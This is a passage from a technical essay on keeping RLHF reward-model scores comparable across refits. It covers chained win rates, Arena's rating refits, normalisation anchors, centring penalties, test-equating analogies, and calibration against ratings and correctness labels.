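Keeping only the updates that appear to help adds another bias. Suppose a developer does this with updates that make no real difference, measuring each gain with a standard error of 0.10. The updates that pass will have an average measured gain of 0.08 points. After nine of them, chaining their gains would give the latest policy a predicted win rate of 67% against the first, although the two are equally good. To remove this bias, the developer can use one set of comparisons to decide which updates to keep and a fresh set to measure their gains.

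Nie and colleagues' results allow a rough check of a real chain. The rise in win rate against GPT-4o from 37.4% to 46.2% implies that the seventh version would beat the third 59% of the time. If the human win rate at each of the four links between these versions was between 50.2% and 52.5%, the seventh would beat the third 51% to 60% of the time, which is compatible with the result against GPT-4o. The reward models' win rates over the same links imply 64% to 77%, because a gap of a few percentage points between reward models and judges at each link compounds into a serious overestimate over four.

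### A test on summaries of Reddit posts

Subtracting log odds gives the right answer only if one set of scores fits all the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation results can be used to test this condition because they include comparisons of two systems with each other and with the same three opponents. One system, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the text. The other, the 60k model, is the policy trained on 60,000 labels. The three opponents were the human-written reference summaries, a supervised model trained to imitate such summaries, and that supervised model after further training on 60,000 labels.

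On Reddit posts, lead-3 beat the reference summaries 97% of the time and the 60k model beat them 96% of the time. The log odds are 3.48 and 3.18, a difference of 0.30, which predicts that lead-3 would beat the 60k model 57% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for each opponent and for a second dataset of news articles, with 95% intervals for sampling error.

| How often lead-3 beats the 60k model | Reddit posts | News articles |
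|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 55% (52–58%) | 60% (57–63%) |
| Through the reference summaries | 57% (46–68%) | 61% (54–67%) |
| Through the supervised model | 50% (38–62%) | 67% (61–72%) |
| Through the supervised model with further training | 43% (38–48%) | 67% (62–71%) |

For Reddit posts, the prediction from the reference summaries is close to the direct result, but partly by luck. Its interval is wide, and because the published percentages are whole numbers, rounding alone would allow anything from 50% to 65%. The last link is more precise, but it wrongly implies that lead-3 loses to the 60k model, since the further-trained supervised model lost to lead-3 75% of the time and to the 60k model 80% of the time. The whole interval is below 50%, so a developer with only this link would confidently have picked the wrong system. The link's estimate is 0.49 points from the direct one, about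 four standard errors, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Allowing for the majority vote among three judges changes the predictions by only about a percentage point.

One possible reason is that judges look for different things depending on which models they are comparing. The 60k model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts, compared with 6% for the further-trained supervised model. A judge who checked mainly for copying could easily decide between a copied summary and a paraphrase, but would need another criterion to choose between lead-3 and the 60k model.

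Comparing two policies through a linking policy can give the wrong result even if the Bradley-Terry model holds for every post. Suppose policy A beats the linking policy 75% of the time on every post. Policy B beats it almost always on half the posts and 50% of the time on the other half, which also averages about 75%. A and B look equally good by this measure. But B beats A almost always on the first half and 25% of the time on the second, so it wins about 62% overall. The average win rate doesn't capture how each policy's results vary across posts.

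Using several links at least reveals the problem, because their estimates should agree within their errors. On news articles, all three links correctly put lead-3 ahead, but two overestimated its lead by about two standard errors. Successive policies from one training run are probably more alike than the systems in this test, which should make links between them more reliable. They may be less alike if the developer changes the prompts, the annotation guidelines or the starting model between rounds.

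### How Arena refits its ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has a similar problem because new models keep joining its leaderboard while old ones are removed. The leaderboard first used Elo ratings that changed after every vote. In 2023 LMSYS, which then ran it, switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and reported much more stable ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that ratings updated after every vote adapt when conditions change but never settle, whereas a fit to all the data converges on the true ratings, if fixed true ratings exist.

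Because Arena fits all the ratings together, a model's rating can move even if nobody has voted on it recently. If its rating came from beating a model that later does badly against newly added models, both ratings fall. Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the range of chess ratings, and calls this "purely cosmetic". Adding 1,000 doesn't anchor the scale, since the meaning of a 1,000 rating still depends on where the fit puts its zero point.

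Arena also tries to keep the choice of matches from affecting the ratings. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models may appear in more battles than others, and Arena reweights the votes in the fit to compensate. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard.

Changes in method also change the ratings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from a new kind of battle that starts in the middle of a user's conversation with one model. These battles involve longer and harder prompts. Arena planned to add votes going back to March and warned that existing scores might shift slightly. It also found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies, so it added a term to the fit for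 each bias. In January 2026, more consistent filtering of votes had changed the rankings only slightly, though scores could change more for models with few votes.

Comparing two models within one release of the leaderboard is therefore safer than comparing ratings published months apart. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the leaderboard's code, includes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124 and an earlier preview has 1,098. On the chess scale, that gap implies a 54% win rate for the newer version, or 51% to 56% with the published uncertainties if the two errors are independent. Arena also publishes its full history of scores and suggests plotting the average of the top five models since 2023. Each point comes from a different fit, so part of any rise could come from changes in the scale or the method.

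Arena's leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks using tools, uses signals such as whether users mark a task as successful, instead of votes between two answers. Arena originally measured each model's effect against a baseline that was typically an even mix of the available models. A strong new model could therefore lower all the other models' scores, just as output D did when scores had to sum to zero. On 18 November 2026, Arena announced that it now anchors these scores to a set of established models, so that a score no longer drops just because the average has changed (reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*).

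Anchoring doesn't remove selection effects. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies with more models on Arena tended to have higher top scores. Larger companies may build better models, but more entries also give them more chances of a lucky result. If a company tested ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and released the one with the highest rating, chance alone would raise that rating by about 17 points on the chess scale. Arena lets companies test several unreleased variants, but marks the released model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes.

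### When to believe a reported gain

The most convincing evidence that a policy has improved is a direct comparison with the earlier policy, using fresh human judgements on prompts that neither policy trained on. The comparison should also be fair to both policies. In conversations, Nie and colleagues showed judges a reply from each version at every turn, then continued with a randomly chosen one so that neither version could steer the conversation in its favour.

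Smaller gains take more comparisons to confirm. With 1,024 comparisons, a win rate of 52.5% is only 1.6 standard errors above an even split. It would take about 250,000 comparisons for a win rate of 50.2% to be two standard errors above. A series of small gains is more believable if the latest policy also beats one from several rounds earlier, because the expected gap is larger and the result doesn't depend on every comparison between the intervening rounds.

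Even a very large win rate can reflect the judges' habits. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same group of people whose choices had trained it. On Reddit posts, their judges preferred the 60k model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the judges weren't measuring the quality the researchers wanted. The judges also preferred the 60k model to the original model 96% of the time, and the researchers' own accuracy check supported that preference. They checked 30 summaries from each model and found 26 of the 60k model's accurate, compared with 6 of the original's. The 60k model was therefore more accurate than the original, but the 96% can't be taken as a measure of overall quality.

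A gain measured only by a reward model deserves much less confidence, especially if the policy was trained against that model. The gain is more credible if it also appears under a reward model fitted to separate comparisons, and if human judges confirm a sample of the results.

It is also easier to show that one policy beats another than to show that another round of training generally helps. A standard error calculated from the comparisons accounts only for variation in the choice of prompts and judges. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their charts of story continuations because they had no estimate of the largest source of variation, the differences between training runs. A developer choosing which of two finished policies to release can ignore those differences, but one deciding whether to pay for another round of training needs results from several runs.

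## Holding the scale fixed with reference outputs and normalisation

The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to rescale them after every refit. The developer chooses a set of outputs, scores them with the new reward model and calculates their mean m and standard deviation s. Every score r then becomes

(r − m) / s

so the chosen outputs always average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Some developers subtract m and skip the division. Either way, what stays constant depends on which outputs are in the set. Outputs that stay the same from refit to refit act as a fixed anchor. If the set changes along with the policy, the anchor moves and takes the scale with it. No choice of set can undo a re-ranking.

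### Averages that move with the policy

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues gave their rewards zero mean and a constant standard deviation, which they described as a typical preprocessing step. To compute the reward, they normalised the scores from each of several reward models separately and then averaged them, so a model with widely spread scores had no more influence than the others.

Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the rewards every 100,000 steps of play, or 500 times in a run of 50 million steps. They found the target standard deviation of 0.05 by trial and error and considered it important for stable training, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. Their store of past play held no rewards, and the current reward model supplied them whenever the algorithm drew on the store. Each rescaling therefore applied to old experience immediately, and only the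 critic still reflected the old scale. But they calculated the mean and standard deviation for rescaling from every clip labelled so far. On the fullest schedule, that collection grew from 500 labels to 6,800, so the earliest clips eventually made up about 7% of the set whose mean reward defined zero.

McKinney and colleagues normalised rewards with an exponential moving average, which gives recent outputs the most weight. They wanted a steadier target for the critic and a reward scale that let them reuse the same training settings. They argue that normalising can't change the best policy. That holds for an agent that only maximises reward over episodes of fixed length, but not when training includes a KL penalty.

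A moving anchor can hide progress. Suppose each round's policy is 1 point better than the last and every round contributes the same number of outputs. The table shows the average scores the newest and first policies would receive in rounds 1 to 4, with no division by the standard deviation.

| Outputs that define zero | Newest policy | First policy |
|---|---|---|
| The first policy's | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
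| All outputs so far | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 |
| The newest policy's | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1, −2, −3 |

When scores are normalised against all outputs so far, the newest policy's score rises by only half of the progress, and the first policy's score falls by the other half. With a moving average, the score measures the policy's speed of improvement rather than its quality. If quality rises by 0.01 points per update and the average moves 1% of the way towards each new value, the average settles 1 point behind. The score then stays at 1 for as long as the policy keeps improving at that rate.

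Moving anchors are still useful for keeping rewards at a size the learning algorithm can handle, which is why these researchers used them. But the resulting scores shouldn't be used to chart progress across rounds.

### A frozen policy as the anchor

To keep the reward scale consistent across training, Ziegler and colleagues calculated the reward's mean and standard deviation on fresh outputs of the original language model, using prompts from the task. These outputs need no labels, so the set can be large. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of the mean is about 0.03 standard deviations. Hugging Face later reproduced this work's learning curves closely, and its account, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, covers reward normalisation.

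This recipe holds the zero point and the spread fixed only on average over all prompts. The standard deviation also combines differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts, and comparisons within a prompt do not determine the differences between prompts.

Suppose the rewards for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. In one refit, the prompts' free constants happen to have a standard deviation of 2, so the overall standard deviation is √(1 + 4), or 2.24. In the next refit, the constants are all equal, so the overall standard deviation is 1. After normalisation, two answers to the same prompt whose rewards were 1 point apart are 0.45 points apart in the first case and 1 point apart in the second, although both reward models predict identical preferences.

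The difference affects the policy. If the scores are normally distributed and β is 0.1, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 10 nats with the first reward model and 50 nats with the second. Sampling several answers per prompt and measuring the standard deviation within prompts would avoid this discrepancy.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes reward gaps harder to interpret, even when it works as intended. Before the division, a gap of 1 means that judges prefer the better answer 73% of the time. Afterwards, it means one standard deviation of the rewards for the original model's outputs, and the matching preference rate depends on how large that standard deviation was. The division can also magnify the errors of a reward model that has learned very little, as the division in GRPO can.

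The original model's outputs also become less relevant as the policy improves. Fixing the spread of their rewards does little to constrain the gaps between the much better answers the policy now produces in training. This is partly an advantage, because if new comparisons show that the old reward model exaggerated the gap between two excellent answers, the correction remains visible when the anchor outputs are elsewhere on the scale.

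### Human-written references at zero

Stiennon and colleagues anchored the scale to text written by people. Their dataset paired each Reddit post with its author's own summary. After training a reward model, they shifted its scores so that these summaries scored 0 on average, without changing the spread. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did much the same for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Before reinforcement learning began, they shifted the scores so that demonstrations written by their labellers scored 0 on average.

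A positive score on this scale means that a summary is better than a typical human one, and it keeps that meaning from one refit to the next as long as the judges' standards don't change. Judges preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human ones 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. If the reward model matched the judges and quality varied little from post to post, the two models' summaries would average about 0.45 and −0.28.

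In training, holding the scale fixed mainly helps the critic. Stiennon and colleagues also initialised the critic from the reward model's parameters. If this is done in each new round, the critic starts on roughly the right scale, however the last refit of the reward model changed it.

This method doesn't fix the spread of the scores, so a gap of 1 still means a 73% preference, to the extent that the reward model is calibrated. But the developer has to notice when a refit stretches the scores and adjust β to match. With Ziegler and colleagues' recipe, β mostly keeps its effect across refits, but a gap of 1 no longer has that fixed meaning.

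As with the frozen policy, a single average over all prompts does not fix the constant for each prompt. A stricter version would subtract the reference's score on the same prompt, so that any constant a refit adds to that prompt's scores cancels exactly. However, a poorly written reference would make every answer to its prompt look good, which would distort averages over prompts but not the order of answers within one.

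### Penalties that centre scores during training

A developer can also build the zero point into the reward model by adding a penalty to its loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison:

η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Preference comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Unless that constant is fixed, the lowest or median score across an ensemble of models is meaningless. A penalty that pulls the average score of each pair of responses towards zero fixes the constant for each prompt.

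Centring doesn't make reward models agree on which answers are best, because it doesn't change how each model ranks them. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preferences, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. The standard deviation of accuracy on held-out comparisons was less than one percentage point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, for both summaries and chat.

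Hong and colleagues' penalty on each batch's average score sounds like nearly the same thing but is much weaker on individual prompts. Let μ be the average score over the whole dataset and v the variance of the pairs' midpoints. For a random batch of n pairs, the expected penalties, before weighting, are

each pair separately: 4(μ² + v)
batch average: μ² + v/n

Both push μ to zero, but with 64 pairs in a batch, the batch penalty gives variation between prompts only 1/64 of the weight it gives the overall average.

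Hong and colleagues tested their penalty using preferences labelled by a gold reward model. Reward models trained with the penalty on 51,200 pairs agreed with the gold model better than those trained with four other losses, whether or not the prompts, or the language models that wrote the answers, had appeared in the training data. When a policy was trained against the penalised reward model, its gold score kept rising, while the score of a policy trained against an ordinary reward model levelled off in the second half of training.

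They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a public preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its pairs by difficulty. The results in the row without a penalty are for a reward model that another team had published.

| Penalty weight | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
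| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

A stronger penalty lowers accuracy on easy pairs and raises it on hard ones, so overall accuracy barely changes. The trend also holds among the three models that Hong and colleagues trained, so the other team's training choices can't explain it. They consider the change worthwhile because earlier work found that accuracy on the hard pairs best predicted how well the trained policy would do. In their own test, a policy trained with a penalty weight of 0.001 gave answers 39% shorter than one trained without the penalty. It won 9.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 8.4% without the penalty, a gap small enough to be chance.

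Their explanation of why the penalty works is doubtful. They write that it pulls hardest on answers with extreme scores, but the derivative of a squared batch average is the same for every answer in the batch. Fixing the zero point is not enough to explain the gains either, since two of the losses that did worse also fix it. One adds separate terms that push chosen answers above zero and rejected answers below it, and was consistently less accurate than the ordinary loss. The other divides the gap between two scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, which fixes the zero point but leaves the spread free. It did worse than the ordinary loss in every test.

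### Why centring is not anchoring

A centring penalty holds the average reward of the training data at zero, but the training data change from round to round. If the developer pools all the comparisons, the batch penalty sets zero at the average reward of all outputs so far, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

Centring each pair can do more damage, because it also affects the gaps. Take outputs A, B, C and D, all answers to one prompt, with true gaps of 1, 1 and 2. Judges compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, equally often and many times over. Each output has its own score, and the loss includes the penalty on each pair. The best fit is then:

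| Penalty weight | B above A | C above B | D above C | D above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.66 | 3.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | −0.11 | 1.02 | 1.40 |

The penalty pulls the scores of the old pair, A and B, up towards zero and those of the new pair, C and D, down towards zero. The first comparison it reverses is the one between B and C, which links the two pairs. At a weight of 0.1, B scores above C although judges prefer C 73% of the time. A neural reward model shares its parameters between outputs, so the distortion would differ, but the penalty would still pull scores in the same direction and make successive rounds look more alike than they are. With large batches, the batch penalty would leave these gaps almost unchanged.

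Pair centring is safer when every pair contains the same kinds of answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it for a reward model that gives high scores to correct mathematical derivations and answers and low scores to faulty ones. If every pair contains one correct and one faulty answer, zero lies between their scores in every round. The paper credits the centring penalty with separating good answers from bad, citing well-separated score distributions as evidence, but ordinary Bradley-Terry training also pushes these scores apart.

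### Defaults in current libraries

Open-source libraries differ on whether to centre rewards by default. In Hugging Face's TRL library, the pair penalty is off by default, and the guide *Reward Modeling* recommends a weight of 0.01 when it is used. The guide says the common alternative is to calculate the model's average score and subtract it afterwards. EasyDeL, another training library, has a setting of the same name that is on by default at 0.1. A team that switched between the libraries without checking this setting could change its reward scale without changing its data. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge how language models call software tools, also uses Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty.

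The research institute Ai2 lists three implementation details for its reward-model training script, and none of them is normalisation. One is the standard deviation of the output layer's random initial weights, which is about 1/64 for a representation with 4,096 entries. The earlier example, in which two refits typically placed zero 1.4 points apart, used the same value.

OpenRLHF offers optional reward normalisation for a reward model that runs on its own server, but much of the normalisation now happens during policy training. The library's algorithms include GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and a method that subtracts an average reward, which the library describes as robust to reward scales. These options help the policy learn from whatever scale it receives, but they don't make this month's scores comparable with last month's.

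### Comparing old outputs in every batch

Subtracting an anchor's score doesn't show whether the reward model has placed the anchor correctly relative to the newest outputs. That depends on whether judges have compared them. An anchor that drops out of the comparisons keeps its score of 0, but its distance from every other output becomes an extrapolation.

Stiennon and colleagues' data collection guarded against this. For each post, they drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the human references and various baselines, and sent pairs of them to the judges. Judges therefore kept comparing the references that defined zero on the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues checked progress by comparing the original model's outputs with the current policy's, and these comparisons had the same effect when they joined the training data.

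The simplest method is to fix the score of one output. With A held at 0, outputs B and C score 1 and 2, and they keep those scores when D enters at 4. But any error in A's comparisons shifts every other score. Suppose A is compared only with B, and a new batch of judges prefers B to A 65% of the time instead of 73%. B's score falls from 1 to 0.62, and C and D fall with it to 1.62 and 3.62. All three appear to have got worse by 0.38, although the outputs have not changed.

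Anchoring to several outputs reduces the error. If the developer holds the average of A, B and C at its old value of 1, the same batch gives scores of 0.25, 0.87, 1.87 and 3.87. D now moves by only 0.13, a third as much as before. The change in A, which did not show in the earlier scores, is now visible.

Old anchors, like fixed opponents, eventually become too easy to beat. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap between D and A would have a standard error of about 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the gap between D and C. The developer can retire A and use C and D as anchors for the next round, keeping their established scores of 2 and 4. Each replacement carries forward the error in those scores, so old and new anchors should overlap for a round or two, and anchors should be replaced only as often as precision requires.

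### Common questions in educational tests

Examination boards have a similar problem. The questions and pupils change each year, so a higher average could mean stronger pupils or an easier exam. Educational statisticians call the solution test equating. Many of them use the Rasch model, in which the log odds of a correct answer equal the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a pupil and a question instead of two competitors, and it has the same free constant.

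The usual remedy is to repeat some test questions from one year to the next, which serve the same purpose as old outputs in preference learning. Kolen and Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* recommends that these common questions make up at least a fifth of a test of 40 or more questions and resemble the whole test in content and difficulty. For preference learning, this suggests using more than a handful of anchors and drawing them from more than one subject.

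One way for the board to use the common questions is to fit each year separately and then convert the new scale to the old one. It multiplies new values by the ratio of the common questions' standard deviations, old to new, then adds a constant to make their averages equal. Ordinary regression is unsuitable because its conversions in the two directions don't undo each other. In the earlier example where a refit swapped two answers, regression multiplies gaps by 1.2 going from old to new and by 0.53 coming back, so a round trip shrinks them by about a third. Using the ratio of standard deviations, the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.67, so a round trip leaves the gaps unchanged.

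Alternatively, the board can fit both years together, giving each common question a single difficulty. Refitting a reward model on all the comparisons so far does the same kind of joint fit. It puts every output on one scale, but the scale is new, so earlier policies need rescoring before anyone compares them. The board can instead hold the common questions at their old difficulties and fit everything else around them. Similarly, a developer could penalise a reward model for changing the scores of its anchors.

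A reference output can become unreliable, just as an exam question used to link two papers can. If the question leaks or its topic leaves the syllabus, the board has to remove it from the link. Suppose the rewards of five saved outputs change by +0.5, +0.4, +0.6, +0.5 and −1.0 when the reward model is refitted, and the last output is full of emoji, which judges have come to dislike. The average change is +0.2. Subtracting it would leave the other four outputs 0.3 points too high on average, and a new policy that had made no progress would appear to have gained 0.3. Excluding the emoji output raises the average change to +0.5, and subtracting that removes the error.

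This check works only if judges' opinions of most of the anchors haven't changed. If judges had come to dislike long answers and four of the five anchors were long, the procedure would discard the fifth, even though judges' opinion of it was the same as before. The changes in score can't show which group is still reliable, so the developer needs a reason other than the scores for dropping an anchor, and should save outputs of many kinds from the start.

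The check should also use new judgements, since the reward model's scores may still reflect old ones. Detecting a half-point change in the gap between A and B, at two standard errors, takes about 160 comparisons in each period. This is feasible for a few dozen pairs, but not for every kind of answer a chatbot gives.

The table sets the remedies against the ways a scale can fail.

| Remedy | Zero point | Spread | Re-ranking | If the policy outgrows the anchor |
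|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising on all labelled outputs, or a moving average | Moves with the data | Moves with the data | No effect | Anchor keeps up, but hides progress |
| Normalising on a frozen policy's outputs | Fixed on average, not for each prompt | Fixed for that policy's outputs | No effect | Says little about gaps between good answers |
| Human references at mean 0 | Fixed on average, not for each prompt | Free | No effect | References need continued comparison |
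| Pair-centring penalty | Set for each prompt, but moves with the pairs | Shrinks gaps between rounds | Can cause it at high weights | Midpoint keeps up, but hides progress |
| Batch-centring penalty | Set overall, but moves with the data | Not directly fixed | Not prevented | Average keeps up, but hides progress |
| Old outputs in every batch | Links rounds, but still needs a fixed value | Better evidence on gaps between rounds | Can correct mistakes | Needs newer, closer anchors |
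| Common outputs with drift checks | Fixed if most anchors are stable | Fixed by the anchors' standard deviation | Can reveal it among anchors | Overlapping replacements, with growing error |

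## Tying scores to ratings, probabilities and outcomes

An anchor can keep the same score through every refit, but that score is arbitrary. If a developer fixes an old output's score at 2, a new output that scores 3 is better by a known amount, but both could still be bad. Other remedies tie scores to information outside the comparisons, such as ratings out of five or whether an answer is correct. After a refit, the developer checks the new scores against those ratings or outcomes and corrects the scale if they no longer match.

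### Calibrated preferences and the open zero point

A method of prediction is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability p happen a fraction p of the time:

P(event happens | predicted probability = p) = p, for every p

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, apply this to a reward meant to be the probability that an answer is correct. About 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should then be correct. To measure how far a reward is from this standard, they sort its predictions into ten bins of equal width and find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the fraction of answers that are correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

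A reward can have a low calibration error without being useful. If half of all answers are correct, a reward of 0.5 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). The constant reward has a Brier score of 0.25, and a reward that predicts every outcome exactly has a score of 0.

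A Bradley-Terry reward model predicts preferences, so it is calibrated if judges choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the gap between the two scores implies. Calibrating these predictions can correct the spread of the scores, for example by halving them all if the gaps are twice as wide as they should be. But it can't determine the zero point for any prompt, because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

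One of the reward models that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested was trained on 26 million comparisons and picked the better answer in 95% of pairs on RM-Bench. When they treated its raw scores as the log odds that a single answer was correct, the scores implied a 90% chance where the true rate was 47%. The comparisons had trained the model to tell which answer was better, but not to give a score of zero to an answer with an even chance of being correct.

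### Ratings combined with comparisons

Absolute ratings fix the zero point. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and how strongly. A reward model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings usually gives scores between 0 and 4, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. Its loss is the average squared error, so if its errors average zero, adding a constant c to every score raises the loss by c².

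But marks out of five are coarse, and annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness marks. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the ratings model further on the comparisons, weighting each by the strength of the preference. Its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 93.0% to 93.7%, compared with 92.7% for a model trained only on comparisons.

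Accuracy improved, but the scores no longer stayed on the 0-to-4 scale. The best version reached 94.1% accuracy, with benchmark scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.65. A response scoring −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected. The researchers had extrapolated the change in the model's parameters by a factor of 1.52, which may have widened the range, but the comparison loss would not have kept the scores between 0 and 4 even without that step. They also tried training on comparisons first and ratings second, which should leave the scores on the 0-to-4 scale, but accuracy was only 92.2%.

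Ratings can instead stay in the fit throughout. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Each expert rated the paintings in one category from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of them. The experts never compared paintings from different categories, so each category had its own free constant, as each prompt does in a preference dataset.

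The researchers chose paintings to which the experts had given similar marks. While fitting scores to the comparisons, they repeatedly pulled these paintings' scores towards their marks, then converted all the scores to the 1-to-5 scale. The results of two different fitting methods differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the marked paintings. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both methods used the same marks. Still, a developer could do something similar by collecting marks for a sample of each round's outputs and including them in the reward model's loss.

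### Probabilities over quality grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. The probabilities come from the language model's own predictions for the digits, and the answer's score is its average grade. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a grade drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

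P(A preferred to B) = sum over grades i of P(A gets i) × P(B gets less than i)

Suppose A is equally likely to get 7 or 8, and B to get 6 or 7. A's grade is higher 75% of the time and tied otherwise. If both answers drop by four grades, so that A gets 3 or 4 and B gets 2 or 3, the prediction is still 75%. A bounded scale limits how far the zero point can move, but comparisons alone don't determine it. Before any further training, the zero point comes from the language model's existing association of 8 with good answers and 3 with poor ones.

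To fix the grades more firmly, the researchers added labels to the training data. Training moves answers labelled bad towards grades 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. With A labelled good and B normal, the lower pair of grades in the example no longer fits. The labels don't determine whether a good answer gets a 7 or a 9, and the comparison part of the training pushes winning answers towards the top of their band. Grades can therefore still drift within a band from one refit to the next.

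Adding the labels to training on comparisons cut the calibration error, measured by band, from 10.6% to 5.2%. The original language model's error was 26.7%. On 100 good and 100 bad answers picked by experts, the final model put the good ones in the top band and the bad ones in the bottom band. Ordinary answers, which make up most of a policy's output, would be a harder test.

The labels hardly changed ranking accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks without them and 73.9% with them. The researchers suspect noise in the labels, which an AI model produced with simple manual correction. A team that switched to another labelling model between rounds could also shift the bands without noticing.

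### The probability of being correct

Agnihotri and Kapoor do without comparisons in setting the reward. A language model with a specially trained output layer reads a maths problem and an answer, and estimates the probability p that the answer is correct. The researchers correct this estimate with two numbers, a and b:

log odds of the reward = a × (log odds of p) + b

They fitted a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, so an estimate of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. Here a stretches the scale and b shifts it, as a change of units does. If the labels compared answers, b would cancel, but each label concerns a single answer, so the labels determine both a and b.

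The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 answers it wrote during training. The calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 when they read the probabilities from the ordinary output of the same underlying language model and applied the same kind of correction. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout the run, so a rise of more than about 0.02 in the average reward would have meant a real rise in accuracy.

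The reward model, a and b all stayed fixed during the run, so the check tests a changing policy but not a changing scale. The policy didn't change drastically, with its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rising from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on the less calibrated reward gave 75.5%. With only one run of each, the researchers don't claim that better calibration produced a better policy.

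Calibration was worse on hard problems. In a separate run on problems that the original policy mostly failed, the estimated probability averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. An invented example shows why the mix of correct and wrong answers matters. Suppose a certain kind of working appears in 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of a policy's answers are correct, an answer with this working has an 80% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 45% if only 17% of the policy's answers are correct, and rises to 97% if 90% are.

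A calibrated reward may have to change an old answer's score when the policy improves. A score of 0.8 still means the same thing, but an answer that used to score 0.8 may now need a score of 0.97. This change is score drift by definition, but keeping the old score would then make the reward less accurate.

Recalibration needs few labels, but it is not exact. On coding problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090 with 100 labelled answers. If half the answers are correct, an estimate of that share from 100 labels has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Two rounds calibrated on separate samples of this size could easily differ by 7 points by chance. With 1,000 labels per round, that difference would fall to about 2 points.

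### Corrections from public ratings

A public leaderboard may be the closest thing to an outside standard for chat. Zhu and colleagues use ratings from one such leaderboard, Arena, to correct reward models that overrate certain policies. In their main example, the ratings implied that the small model Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO should beat GPT-4o mini 42% of the time. By their measure of the mismatch, one reward model's scores implied about 79%.

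The CHARM method adds a constant to all of the overrated policy's scores, chosen so that the predicted win rate matches the win rate implied by the ratings. It then uses the adjusted scores to label the better answer in each of 20,000 pairs and trains the reward model on those pairs. Fine-tuning the same reward model directly on about 55,000 Arena votes worked much worse, lowering its accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 60.4%.

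Leaderboard ratings change when Arena refits them, so the researchers repeated the correction with later ratings, in which GPT-4o mini had gained 43 points and the Gemma model 62.

| Ratings used | GPT-4o mini | Gemma model | Implied win rate for Gemma | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | | | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Earlier | 1,273 | 1,216 | 42% | 73.9% | 71.5% |
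| Later | 1,316 | 1,278 | 45% | 72.5% | 71.4% |

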